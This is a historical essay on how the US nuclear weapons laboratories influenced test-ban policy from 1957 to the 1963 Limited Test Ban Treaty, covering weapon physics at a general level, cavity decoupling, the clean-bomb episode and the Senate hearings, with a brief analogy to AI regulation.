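# Nuclear weapons laboratories, test bans and the Stockpile Stewardship bargain

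## What the weapons laboratories do and what a test ban takes from them

Three government laboratories, Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Livermore in California, design and engineer US nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1992 they carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests, explosions that release energy from a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction. From 1957 on, their leaders advised presidents and senators against treaties that would have ended these tests, and their advice helped weaken or stop several of those treaties. In 1995 the laboratory directors accepted a ban on all nuclear explosions, and the government committed itself to Stockpile Stewardship, a large research programme that maintains the weapons through experiments and computer simulation. The United States signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996 but has not ratified it, and the treaty is not in force.

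People disagree about whether the money bought the directors' consent. The question has recently become relevant to artificial intelligence too, because an international agreement to limit AI would shrink the work of the companies whose experts governments turn to for advice. Any answer depends first on what a test ban took from the laboratories.

### Three laboratories, two of them rivals

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the atomic bomb, set up Los Alamos in 1943. Sandia grew out of a Los Alamos engineering division and became a separate laboratory in the late 1940s. Its engineers are responsible for the parts of a weapon that surround the nuclear explosive, such as the arming and firing systems. Livermore opened in 1952, three years after the first Soviet atomic explosion. Its founders, the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, wanted a second design laboratory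 that would compete with Los Alamos.

The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore under contract for more than half a century, and consortia that include the university have run them since. Industrial firms have run Sandia for most of its history. The scientists work for these contractors and are not civil servants, but the federal government is the only customer for their weapons work. The Atomic Energy Commission funded the laboratories until the mid-1970s, and the Department of Energy has funded them since 1977.

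Livermore began badly. Its first two tests, in the spring of 1953, each had a yield, or energy release, equal to that of 200 tons of TNT, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 through September 1992* (2015). Los Alamos devices in the same series yielded between 11 and 61 kilotons (thousands of tons). Livermore's third test, in 1954, yielded 110 kilotons in a series where every Los Alamos device exceeded a megaton (1,000 kilotons). But in 1957 Livermore won the job of designing a warhead small enough for the Navy's Polaris submarine missile, and from then on Los Alamos had a serious rival. The two laboratories had a lot of work to compete for, since the country built about 70,000 warheads of more than 70 types during the Cold War, according to *The Big Science of Stockpile Stewardship* (Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl, 2016). The paper, whose first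 author, Victor Reis, ran the Energy Department's weapons programmes in the 1990s, calls the two design laboratories "fiercely competitive".

### How a two-stage weapon works

A modern American weapon has two stages. The first to go off, the primary, is a fission bomb with a plutonium core, called the pit, surrounded by chemical high explosive. The explosive crushes the pit until the plutonium is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus frees neutrons that split others. The pit also holds a little deuterium and tritium gas, both heavy forms of hydrogen. In a step called boosting, fission heats this gas until it fuses and releases a burst of neutrons, which split far more plutonium than the chain reaction alone would have split before the core flew apart.

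X-rays from the primary then fill a casing around both stages. Their energy compresses and ignites the secondary, the thermonuclear stage, which supplies most of a large weapon's yield.

If the primary gives too little energy, the secondary may not ignite, and a weapon built to yield hundreds of kilotons may yield only a few. *Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) defines a weapon's performance margin as the lowest yield that designers expect from the primary minus the lowest yield that the weapon needs from it. The study was done by JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government on classified matters. Much of the later dispute over test bans concerns the performance margin and whether an old or rebuilt primary will still boost.

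### What a test was

By the 1980s a nuclear test was a slow underground engineering project. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who lived among weapons scientists for two years, described one in a 2008 interview with the physician and antinuclear campaigner Helen Caldicott. Workers in the Nevada desert dug a deep hole and loaded the device into a huge canister full of instruments. They lowered the canister, filled in the hole and withdrew to a control room. The instruments had a tiny fraction of a second to measure the explosion before it vaporised them. The designers saw needles flicker on oscilloscopes and, usually within hours, a crater where the ground had fallen in. By the end of the decade a test cost as much as $50 million. The designers learned how fast the chain reaction had grown and how much energy the explosion had released, and could compare both with their computer codes' predictions.

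The U.S. Department of Energy lists the purpose of 890 of the 1,149 American test explosions as "weapons related". Most of these were development shots, which tried out a new idea or design. Others were proof tests of a finished warhead. In 1971, for instance, the government exploded the warhead of the Spartan anti-missile missile under Amchitka Island in Alaska, with a yield of just under five megatons. Only a small number checked weapons that the laboratories had taken from the deployed stockpile, although the reliability of deployed weapons later became the main public argument for testing.

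Another 100 explosions measured weapons effects, usually for the Defense Department. In one 1972 test, radiation traveled down a tapering pipe 2,000 feet long into chambers that held the equipment under study, while fast-closing doors kept out the debris that followed. Another 88 were safety experiments, many with almost no nuclear yield, to find out what would happen in an accident. The rest were joint tests with Britain, trials of nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and research on detecting other countries' tests.

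The 1,149 explosions make up 1,054 tests, because some tests set off several devices at once. The busiest year was 1962, with 98 tests. The register lists 423 tests from 1962 through 1969, about one a week. The average fell to 24 a year in the 1970s and 17 in the 1980s, long before any treaty required testing to stop.

### What a designer loses under each kind of ban

A ban on tests in the atmosphere, the oceans and space, such as the treaty of 1963, takes little from the weapons laboratories. It makes the largest explosions impractical, along with experiments on the effects of high-altitude bursts, but design work moves underground. The United States carried out 47 tests in 1963 and 47 in 1964.

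A yield threshold can restrict the laboratories more, depending on where negotiators set it. The American and Soviet governments chose 150 kilotons in 1974. Under that limit, designers have to test larger warheads at reduced yield and calculate how they would perform at full yield, but they can still fire a primary at full strength and observe it igniting a secondary. Drell and colleagues thought that fixing a very serious fault in a stockpile weapon might require tests of this kind, and that useful ones would exceed about 10 kilotons. A 150-kiloton limit leaves ample room for them.

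Most of the damage to the laboratories' work comes from limiting tests to a few kilotons or less. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) tabulates what foreign states could gain from secret tests, and its column for experienced testers applies equally to the United States. With tests of up to 20 kilotons, an experienced state can fully develop some primaries and small thermonuclear weapons. Below one or two kilotons, it can develop a primary only in part and cannot test whether that primary would set off a secondary.

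In a test of about 500 tons, a designer can still see the boost gas ignite and begin to burn, and can use that to estimate how the same primary would perform at full yield. Drell and colleagues accepted that this gave the laboratories a real argument for such tests. But they found that a few years of testing would improve the computer codes without showing whether a part manufactured differently twenty years later would work. Checking such parts would require testing the rebuilt weapons themselves indefinitely, and the ban would no longer be comprehensive. Tests of up to 100 tons show only the fission that comes before boosting, which the panel considered a partial and possibly misleading guide.

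Hydronuclear experiments go critical for an instant and release less than four pounds of TNT equivalent. To keep the yield so low, designers have to alter the primary so much that its implosion no longer resembles the real one. The experiments can still show whether a weapon is one-point safe, meaning that an accidental detonation at a single point of the high explosive will not produce a dangerous nuclear yield. Los Alamos and Livermore ran 46 of them for this purpose during a halt in testing from 1958 to 1961, according to the National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012). Half a century later, the laboratories' leaders told the council's committee that they would rather spend the resources on simulation and other experiments.

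The zero-yield rule, which the United States adopted as its position in 1995, forbids even these. It does permit subcritical experiments, in which explosives shock a piece of plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States held 28 of them between 1997 and August 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. Designers can also take X-ray pictures of imploding mock pits made of material other than plutonium, but they cannot observe a primary going critical.

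So a designer loses a great deal when the limit on test yield falls from ten kilotons to a few hundred tons but, according to the JASON panel, very little when it falls from four pounds to zero. The panel included veteran weapons scientists from all three laboratories, which may reassure sceptics who would discount its finding because its chairman, Sidney Drell, favoured a test ban.

### Tests and careers

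Gusterson arrived in Livermore in 1987 as a graduate student. He joined the laboratory's singles' group and its basketball team, went to a different church each Sunday, and based his book *Nuclear Rites* (University of California Press) on the fieldwork. He later wrote in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test* that Livermore's "main product was not nuclear weapons but nuclear tests". Factories elsewhere made the weapons. He thought a test ban could hurt the laboratory more than any other arms control measure.

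A test ban would also have removed the way physicists became weapons designers. Newcomers served as apprentices until they got tests of their own. They had to compete for these, because designers proposed far more ideas than the review committees scheduled. The two laboratories together had about fifteen tests a year when Gusterson arrived. A designer whose test was approved worked on it with a large team of chemists, engineers and machinists, for seventy or eighty hours a week towards the end, and some slept on cots in their offices. People told Gusterson they felt a psychological letdown after the test.

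In his view the tests assessed the scientists as well as the designs, and determined whose judgment counted inside the laboratory. Reis and colleagues, who write as insiders and with evident pride in the programme, also describe the tests as "final exams" for the scientists and engineers. This is probably right, since a critic and a former head of the programme agree on it.

Recruitment depended on the same arrangement. Gusterson told MIT News that many scientists had chosen weapons work because it offered strong funding and fairly free research. They didn't have to write grant proposals or win tenure, and they had more choice of problems than they would have had in industry. A laboratory without tests would have to offer them something else. Established designers could not easily leave for other jobs because their work was largely secret.

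Gusterson was a peace activist before he became an anthropologist, as MIT Technology Review's *Inside the Bomb Factory* (1997) notes, and he came to know Livermore when protesters were at its gates. Yet he does not portray the designers as cynics. In 1995 a senior designer, whose whole career had rested on testing, told him that an inexperienced colleague with a computer code is like a drunk driver, wrongly convinced of his own good judgment. That is a serious argument for testing. People who had learned their trade from tests had good reason to doubt that anyone could learn it otherwise, but they also had the most to lose from a ban. Because their honest opinion and their interest both favored testing, an outsider has trouble telling the two apart.

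### Why governments listened

A government had few places to get a second opinion on the laboratories' technical claims. Nuclear weapon design is secret, and almost everyone with the clearance and experience to judge such claims worked for the laboratories or had once done so. Management also had some say over which insiders spoke. In 1987 Congressman Les Aspin and others asked Livermore's director for a study by Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there who thought the stockpile could stay reliable without tests. According to *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium* (Marsh 1993), the laboratory made Kidder available only on condition that Congress also received a second report. Gerald Marsh wrote his own study for the Navy at Argonne National Laboratory, and hoped it would give the government advice "free of institutional bias".

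The laboratories also had the power to vouch for a weapon, or to decline to. In 1990 the Energy Department reported that factories could probably rebuild most types of old weapon, but that nuclear tests would be necessary to "certify" how the rebuilt weapons performed. Marsh explains that to certify meant to specify the yield to within a small range. That is a much stricter standard than confidence that the weapon will explode with roughly the intended force, and whoever sets the standard has a large influence on whether the country has to test. A president could overrule the directors on this, but would then take the blame for any weapon that later proved faulty.

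Finally, the laboratories had allies in Congress. According to Reis and colleagues, the weapons complex employed more than 100,000 skilled workers in nine states at its Cold War height. Most of them worked in factories, not at the laboratories. New Mexico had two of the three laboratories, and Pete Domenici, a senator from the state from 1973 to 2009, chaired for years the subcommittee that writes the Senate's version of their budget. Such allies mattered more because a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so 34 opponents can always block one. A laboratory director who expressed doubts in a hearing gave those opponents a respectable reason to vote no.

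## 1957 to 1961: the clean bomb, the moratorium and the fear of hidden tests

In the spring of 1957 President Dwight Eisenhower was looking for a way to stop nuclear tests, at least temporarily. Fallout had frightened people around the world since 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Soviet negotiators at disarmament talks in London were calling for a halt. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which funded the weapons laboratories, was the main opponent of a halt inside the administration.

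Strauss at first argued that a ban would cripple the laboratories. He told other officials in April that their best scientists and engineers would drift away, whereas the Soviet government could order its own to stay. General Alfred Starbird, who ran the commission's weapons programmes, warned that a moratorium would endanger laboratory budgets and that public opinion would make it very hard to resume testing.

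These arguments did not persuade Eisenhower. Hewlett and Holl's *A History of the United States Atomic Energy Commission, 1952-1960* describes a meeting on 25 May at which he agreed to offer a twelve-month suspension of tests and said he was confident that Strauss would find a way to keep the laboratories strong. He suspected that the United States might be the hardest country to persuade to limit tests, because its scientists were fascinated by the research that testing made possible.

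### Three physicists at the White House

A month later three physicists gave him a moral argument for testing. Ernest Lawrence and Edward Teller, Livermore's founders, and Mark Mills, the head of its theoretical division, had come to Washington to testify before Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. On 20 and 21 June they told its members that Livermore was learning to build hydrogen bombs with very little fallout. If tests stopped, Lawrence said, the country would have to fight with weapons that would kill 50 million people "that need not have been killed". Teller added that the Soviet Union could muffle large explosions underground, using a method the commission had heard of only the day before. The members were shocked, and Congressman Sterling Cole telephoned the White House to get the three men an appointment.

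Strauss went with them to see the president on 24 June. Lawrence repeated that a failure to develop clean weapons could be a "crime against humanity". Teller described small fusion weapons and peaceful uses for nuclear explosives, and he and Mills argued that nobody could police a ban with certainty. Eisenhower listened calmly and replied that the United States could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms". As they were leaving, he suggested that Americans might want the Soviet Union to have clean bombs too, and might share the technique. This dumbfounded his visitors, who objected on the spot and then again to his aide Andrew Goodpaster, in case the president had not understood their objection.

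Eisenhower complained afterwards that Strauss and his friends made it "look like a crime to ban tests", but he also repeated much of what they had told him. On 26 June he told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within four or five years if tests continued. A week later, according to *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1957), he said that bombs were already 96 per cent clean and invited any country to bring instruments and check. When a reporter asked whether the United States could share clean bombs with the Soviet Union, Eisenhower answered that the scientists would want the Russians to have them as soon as the method was proved, nearly the opposite of what the scientists had told Goodpaster.

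He had not given up on a halt. At the same press conference he said that its political and psychological benefits justified it even at some scientific disadvantage. But opponents of a ban could now say in public that tests would save civilian lives, which was a much more appealing argument than the need to keep laboratories staffed.

Bromley Smith, a White House national security aide, thought the scientists had a professional stake in testing and perhaps "an unconscious desire to reduce the horror" of weapons they had helped create. He still came away convinced that a ban without reliable policing was too risky. David Lilienthal, the commission's first chairman, was more critical, recalling in his journal that Lawrence, Teller and Strauss had once been just as certain that the country's salvation lay in the largest possible hydrogen bomb.

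### What "clean" meant

Most of a bomb's lasting fallout comes from fission, which splits uranium or plutonium into radioactive fragments called fission products. Fusion leaves mainly helium and neutrons. But the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s drew much of their energy from fission, because designers wrapped the fusion stage in uranium, which the neutrons from fusion then split. Replacing this uranium with a metal such as lead made the bomb cleaner but greatly reduced its yield. A bomb that was "96 per cent clean" drew 4 per cent of its yield from fission.

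Percentages of this kind can mislead when the bomb is large. A one-megaton weapon that gets half its energy from fission makes 500 kilotons' worth of fission products, while a 96 per cent clean weapon of the same yield makes 40. The Hiroshima bomb, which ran entirely on fission, yielded about 15 kilotons, so the "clean" weapon still makes more than twice as much of this material. Eisenhower explained the figure slightly differently, as 4 per cent of the fallout from "the original bomb". If the original bomb were the half-fission weapon, that would be 20 kilotons' worth, still more than Hiroshima's.

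Fusion also releases far more neutrons than fission does for the same energy, and they make the surrounding soil, water and air radioactive. Designers considered trapping the neutrons inside the bomb with boron, according to the source notes for chapter nineteen of Gregg Herken's history *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. But boron captures neutrons well only after they have been slowed down, and the plastic that would slow them turned partly into radioactive carbon. A Livermore designer told Herken that this left them with the problem they had started with.

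Clean bombs were also heavy. Herbert York, then Livermore's director, calculated that one would weigh three to five times as much as a standard hydrogen bomb, too much for the missiles the services were planning. For the Polaris missile, Livermore's designers instead surrounded the secondary with enriched uranium, accepting much more fallout to get twice the yield for the same weight.

In August 1957 a reporter asked Eisenhower when the military would start to stockpile the cleaner bombs. He answered that they were already stocking the cleanest bomb they had (White House, *President Eisenhower's Press and Radio Conference #118*, 1957). Six months later Frederick Dearborn, a White House aide, and Captain John Morse, who had been Strauss's special assistant, told him in a *Memorandum to the President* (1958) that the stockpile contained no clean weapons and that the military had little real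 interest in them. Both men were arguing for clean weapons, so their admission is good evidence.

Morse also listed the justifications officials were giving for tests and the damaging reply each invited. One justification was "We test to retain laboratories and scientists", to which he expected opponents to answer that nuclear weapons were immoral and that all development should stop.

Lawrence and Teller were probably sincere. The commission's 1956 Pacific tests had shown that designers could cut fallout sharply, and there was more to learn. But the two men described a research goal as though it were a weapon the country was about to own, and the armed services had not asked for one.

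### The demonstration shot

Eisenhower's invitation to other countries obliged the Atomic Energy Commission to plan a clean explosion that foreigners could measure. According to the commission's *Demonstration Shot for Operation Hardtack* (1957), observers would need to know both the total yield and the part that came from fission to be convinced, but anyone with those two numbers and a sample of the debris could work out important features of the design. Officials therefore looked into adding other materials to the fireball to confuse the analysis, even though the test was meant to win trust. They also considered exploding a clean bomb and an ordinary one of equal yield and comparing the clouds with instrumented rockets, for about a million dollars.

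Neither laboratory was keen. Los Alamos reported that it was making no preparations. Its managers were reluctant to use a small, untried clean device because it might burn poorly and get a large share of its yield from fission in front of the audience. Livermore doubted that anyone could prepare a convincing demonstration in time for the 1958 tests.

The president went ahead and announced the demonstration on 26 March, according to the transcript of *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1958). United Nations scientists would watch a large explosion with drastically reduced fallout. Within weeks, a Buffalo newspaper reported that Teller's influence had waned after an "error" over the clean bomb. Resistance also grew inside the commission. The chosen device, code-named Pinon, would have produced 350 kilotons' worth of fission products. Commission officials said this was seventeen times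 as much as the Hiroshima bomb produced, and warned that Pinon's radioactive carbon would cause thousands of genetic defects over the next 5,000 years. Starbird feared that the blast "might unduly awe rather than mollify the observers", according to *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The head of testing in the Pacific begged Starbird to cancel it. The test never took place, and the Energy Department's register of American tests does not list it.

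### The case for stopping

Some of the most eminent weapons scientists of the Second World War disagreed with Lawrence and Teller, and they gained better access to the president after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Isidor Rabi, a Nobel laureate in physics who headed Eisenhower's scientific advisory committee, told him on 29 October that Eisenhower had made a great mistake in accepting the two men's views, according to the minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (1957).

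Rabi argued that a halt to testing would preserve the American military lead. If both countries went on testing, the United States would get better weapons but the Soviet Union would catch up. His committee believed that the warhead of the new Soviet missile had a weakness that American weapons had once shared, and Rabi thought Soviet designers were certain to find the remedy if they kept testing. Strauss objected that the Soviets could always steal American secrets, and Goodpaster asked how anyone could be sure that they would not test in secret. Eisenhower said that he had often made Rabi's point himself but could not reverse American policy overnight.

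Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, chaired a government panel on the subject in early 1958. When he reported to the National Security Council, only Secretary of State John Foster Dulles asked questions. Bethe recalled that most of the others listened "in stony silence". The president's science advisers then concluded that a halt to testing would preserve a technical advantage that the country would otherwise lose within a few years. They did not ask for a halt before the big Pacific series that summer, because they saw no chance that the commission and the Pentagon would agree, so the laboratories got one more large round of tests.

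York's case suggests that a person's job affected how he saw the matter. He left Livermore for a post in Washington in 1958, and Teller later complained that within two weeks York had "changed his mind about what the laboratory should be attempting to do". This is weak evidence, because it is only one case and Teller was not a neutral witness.

### The Geneva experts and the halt of 1958

The Soviet government announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, having just finished a series of tests. Eisenhower responded by proposing that scientists from both sides first work out whether they could detect violations. They met in Geneva that summer. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the experts agreed that a network of 170 control posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, and 90 per cent of underground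 explosions down to five kilotons. They left vague who would staff the posts and who would decide that a suspicious tremor needed an on-site inspection.

Lawrence served on the American delegation and surprised Bethe by favouring an agreement. He fell ill in Geneva and died in August. Mills had died in a helicopter crash at the Pacific test site in April, so of the three men who had visited the White House, only Teller could still argue against a ban. After the crash, Teller, who had just become Livermore's director, had asked Mills's widow to write to Eisenhower in support of the remaining tests.

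On 22 August 1958 Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. Treaty talks would open on 31 October. All three countries hurried through a last round of tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union fired two more shots in the first days of November. After that none of the three carried out an acknowledged nuclear test for almost three years.

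That summer's tests gave supporters of a ban some encouragement. Opponents had worried that a country could cheat by exploding bombs in space unnoticed, but two American high-altitude shots disrupted radio as far away as Hawaii and Australia. The United States also secretly fired three small bombs above the South Atlantic, and Soviet scientists soon detected them. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, told him that this showed the Geneva scheme could work.

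### Hiding a bomb in a cavity

Underground tests were harder to agree on. Within months of the Geneva report, American officials told the Soviet side that new measurements showed the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. Burr and Montford note that this correction was itself mistaken, but the negotiators lost much of 1959 to it.

In the same year Albert Latter raised a cleverer objection. He was a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, and a Livermore consultant who had written a book with Teller in favour of testing. Latter proposed that a country could cheat by exploding a bomb in the middle of a large underground cavity.

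A bomb packed tightly in rock crushes the rock around it and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a big enough cavity, the hot gas spreads out before it reaches the wall, and its pressure falls too low to crush the rock. The wall flexes and springs back, and much less energy goes into the seismic wave. Specialists call this decoupling.

Latter and his colleagues calculated that exploding a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of about 300. The United States tried this in 1966 with a small bomb in a salt cavity in Mississippi and measured a reduction by a factor of about 70. At that rate, a 5-kiloton explosion would produce the same signal as an ordinary underground explosion of about 70 tons (5,000 divided by 70). The Geneva network, which was meant to detect most explosions of 5 kilotons or more, would very likely have missed it. With a large enough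 cavity, a country cheating on a test ban could in theory have exploded a 350-kiloton bomb and produced the signal of a 5-kiloton one.

Bethe checked the theory and accepted it. He presented it to Soviet scientists in Geneva at the end of 1959, and later wrote that he felt embarrassed to do so because it implied that their government would cheat on a massive scale. Such cheating would be very difficult in practice. To muffle five kilotons fully, a country needs a cavity in salt about 85 metres across. It has to remove about a third of a million cubic metres of salt without attracting attention and keep everyone who worked on the hole quiet. The volume grows in proportion to the yield, so 50 kilotons would take ten times as much digging, and a weapons programme usually needs more than one test.

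The two sides mostly agreed about the physics but disagreed about how much certainty a treaty needed. Christian Herter, who succeeded Dulles as Secretary of State in 1959, would have accepted an imperfect system because he thought a real chance of getting caught would deter cheating. Conservative Republican senators insisted on an ironclad one. Latter's idea helped their case, since no network of seismometers could prove that the Soviet Union had not dug a hole for hidden tests. Herter's standard seems more sensible, but the laboratories' supporters had found a real weakness in the Geneva plan, and Bethe's acceptance of the calculation made their objection hard to dismiss as special pleading.

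In the spring of 1960 the negotiators came fairly close to a treaty banning all tests except small underground ones, which a moratorium would have covered. In May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the chance of an agreement at that month's summit in Paris disappeared.

### Bombs for digging harbours

Teller also wanted nuclear explosions to continue because he thought they could do useful work. He told Eisenhower this in 1957, and the president was soon talking to reporters about tunnels and "moving mountains". Strauss and Teller had discussed blasting a gap in the mountains around Los Angeles to let out the smog. In 1958 White House staff prepared a statement, the Office of the Historian's *Draft Presidential Statement*, that raised the prospect of deep harbours, canals and water for deserts. Livermore set up a programme called Plowshare to pursue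 these ideas, and during the moratorium it planned to blast a harbour out of the coast of north-west Alaska.

Nuclear explosives for digging harbours complicated a test ban because they were also bombs. American and Soviet laboratories could learn about weapons from such explosions if a treaty allowed them, but opponents could accuse the treaty's supporters of denying mankind a great benefit if it didn't. According to Hewlett and Holl, Eisenhower found it painful that the most promising peaceful uses depended on another round of weapons development. The United States never dug a harbour or canal with nuclear explosives.

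### The laboratories without tests

Livermore's designers successfully tested the Polaris warhead in July 1958, but the design was unusually prone to accidental detonation, and they reportedly had not solved the problem when the moratorium stopped testing. The laboratories' strongest practical complaint was that they could no longer fire a weapon to find out whether a fall or a fire might set it off.

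Los Alamos had similar worries about some of its own weapons, and checked them with 35 hydronuclear experiments between January 1960 and August 1961, in shafts on the laboratory's land. Its scientists replaced most of the fissile material in a primary with ordinary uranium, set off the high explosive at one point and counted the neutrons. They then repeated the experiment with slightly more fissile material each time, which let them estimate what the complete weapon would do in an accident without risking a large yield. The biggest nuclear release was equal to less than half a pound of TNT.

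Eisenhower approved the experiments on the understanding that they were not nuclear weapons tests, and the government kept them secret. His view was partly justified, since the chemical explosive in each experiment released far more energy than the fission did. But the experiments briefly produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, and the Soviet Union had no say in what counted as a test. The laboratories and their critics would argue over that definition again in 1995.

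The halt was also less firm than it looked. Eisenhower declared at the end of 1959 that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. The Pentagon constantly pressed him to resume. Officials also wanted to set off nuclear explosions purely to study how well seismometers could detect them. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* records a White House discussion of this research in mid-1960, in which Under Secretary of State Douglas Dillon described the fear that Moscow might break off the talks and declare its own moratorium. He said the Soviets could then test at will, while the United States would have to announce anything it did.

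### The Soviet return to testing

On 1 September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union began testing again. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had been under pressure from his own military, as Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, had been from theirs. Dozens of explosions followed that autumn. The largest, on 30 October, yielded about 50 megatons. Its designers had replaced uranium with lead, and only about 3 per cent of the energy came from fission, which made it about 97 per cent clean by the measure Eisenhower had used in 1957. It still produced about 1,500 kilotons' worth of fission products, roughly a hundred times as much as the Hiroshima bomb.

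The United States fired its first underground shot two weeks after the Soviets resumed testing, but it did not test in the atmosphere until late April 1962, almost eight months after them. This became the standard warning cited by opponents of later test bans. The Soviet government had evidently prepared a large series while it was still negotiating, and the Americans had little ready in response. Kennedy drew much the same lesson. He told the country in March 1962 that he would never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also said, much as Strauss had five years earlier, that large laboratories could not stay fully alert on standby while they waited for another country to break an agreement.

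The record supports only part of this. The Soviet Union announced that it would test and then did so in the open air, rather than cheating in a hidden cavity as Latter and Teller had warned it might. Some of the American delay was political, because Kennedy held back from atmospheric tests that he knew would be unpopular abroad. Strauss's prediction that the best people would drift away from the laboratories is also hard to reconcile with 1962, when the United States had its busiest year of testing.

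The critics had a stronger case about preparation. A test in the Pacific needed ships, aircraft, instruments and an island, and Kennedy had to ask Britain for the use of Christmas Island. A government could solve that problem by paying to keep crews and equipment ready during a ban, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff soon insisted on a promise to do so.

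## 1963: a partial ban and the first safeguards

Kennedy hoped for a ban on all nuclear tests, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led him to push harder for one. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and first discussed a comprehensive ban. According to the Congressional Research Service, they could not agree on how to monitor underground explosions, a problem that had stalled earlier talks many times, so they left underground tests out. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the three governments signed on 5 August, forbids tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

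A country could police such a ban without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which testified for the treaty, summarised the Senate hearings on it in *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963). Harold Brown, the Pentagon's director of research, told senators that nobody could count on hiding an atmospheric test of more than about one kiloton. Instruments could detect a 10-kiloton explosion in space from 100 million kilometres away, two-thirds of the distance to the Sun.

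The partial ban also dealt with fallout. American milk contained nearly twice as much radioactive strontium in May 1963 as a year earlier, though still far less than the federal limit. Moving the tests underground would stop most of this contamination and still let the laboratories design new weapons.

### Teller, Foster and missile defence

Livermore's director, John Foster, was one of the three main witnesses against the treaty that August. The others were Teller and Strauss, the former head of the Atomic Energy Commission. The opponents wanted to keep testing in the atmosphere so that the United States could build bombs as large as the biggest Soviet ones, prove that its missile silos would survive a nearby explosion, develop a working defence against ballistic missiles, and make sure its warheads could get through a Soviet defence.

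Missile defence took up most of the discussion. Interceptors then carried nuclear warheads, and a high-altitude explosion could blind the radars that guided them. Teller argued that Moscow had probably learned how to build such a defence from its 1961 and 1962 tests, and that Khrushchev had signed the treaty to stop Americans from learning the same things. He imagined the Soviet Union installing its system, renouncing the treaty in a day and setting off 100 to 500 explosions over the following week to check that the system worked. If the results were good, Teller said, "they will have won the world", while the United States would need three months to begin useful tests.

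Brown answered that the hard parts of missile defence were problems for radar and computers and had little to do with nuclear explosions. A defender had to spot incoming warheads early, tell them from decoys and track many objects at once. Designers could develop the interceptor's warhead with underground tests. Herbert York, Livermore's first director, thought the attacker would always keep a large advantage. He compared the attacker to a hare racing a tortoise, and said the hare would win if it stayed awake.

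Teller's scenario is hard to believe. The United States conducted 98 tests in its busiest year, and a country that fired hundreds in a week would have no time to learn from one test before the next. The opponents had a stronger argument about whether American warheads could get through a defence. Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara admitted that underground tests could show how radiation would affect a warhead but could not fully show the effects of blast. He replied that getting through depended mainly on decoys and numbers, and other witnesses noted that no American test could reveal how a Soviet defence worked.

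McNamara was less troubled by the other demands. The United States could have built giant bombs in the 1950s and had repeatedly decided not to, because several smaller weapons destroyed more for the same money. Its missiles were so numerous and so widely scattered that enough would survive an attack even if some silos proved weaker than expected. He also thought the treaty favoured the United States because it would slow Soviet efforts to catch up in weapons of up to a few megatons, where the United States led. Rabi had made much the same argument to Eisenhower in 1957.

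### Bradbury and a divided profession

Norris Bradbury, who had directed Los Alamos since 1945, testified for the treaty. *Norris Bradbury, the man who made Los Alamos* (Bartman, 2024), a profile in the laboratory's own magazine, quotes his testimony. Bradbury said he thought he spoke for most of his colleagues in never having seen nuclear weapons as an end in themselves. He called the treaty "the first faint sign of hope that international nuclear understanding is possible". He told the senators that he knew a good deal about weapons but had only a plain citizen's feelings about nations, and that he preferred "to try to follow the path of hope".

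This judgment was more political than technical, and Bradbury presented it that way. Teller also went well beyond physics, warning that the treaty would weaken American alliances, but he was less careful to separate his expertise from his opinions. FAS reported that the conflicting testimony left many senators perplexed.

The laboratories' interests may explain part of the split. Bradbury had been adding non-weapons work since the mid-1950s, including nuclear rockets and basic physics. Nicholas Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos, told Bartman that Bradbury did this partly to keep scientists during a halt in testing, so that he could return them to weapons work if the halt ended. Livermore seems to have depended more on tests. The government's original test budget for the year included $18.6 million for Livermore's own participation and $5.9 million for Los Alamos's, although the two may have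 kept their accounts differently.

A person's current job may also have influenced his position on the treaty. Of the four men who had directed Livermore by 1963, Teller and Foster, who were still there, opposed the treaty, while York and Brown, who had moved to the Pentagon, supported it. Brown worked for the president who wanted the treaty, so his support is weak evidence of his own view. York had since left the Pentagon and was freer to say what he thought.

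*Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a copy of the floor debate record from the CIA's files, records a senator's claim that every witness but one thought the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. Of the exception, he said, "Dr. Teller is Dr. Teller." He overlooked two others, Strauss and the serving director of one of the country's two design laboratories.

### The four safeguards

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, mattered more to the outcome than either laboratory. They told the Senate that the treaty had military disadvantages but was acceptable if the government adopted four safeguards, which were promises about what it would do at home. General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force still said he would probably have advised against the treaty if the government had not already signed it, according to the news report *S.A.C. Head Against Test-Ban Treaty* in Papers Past.

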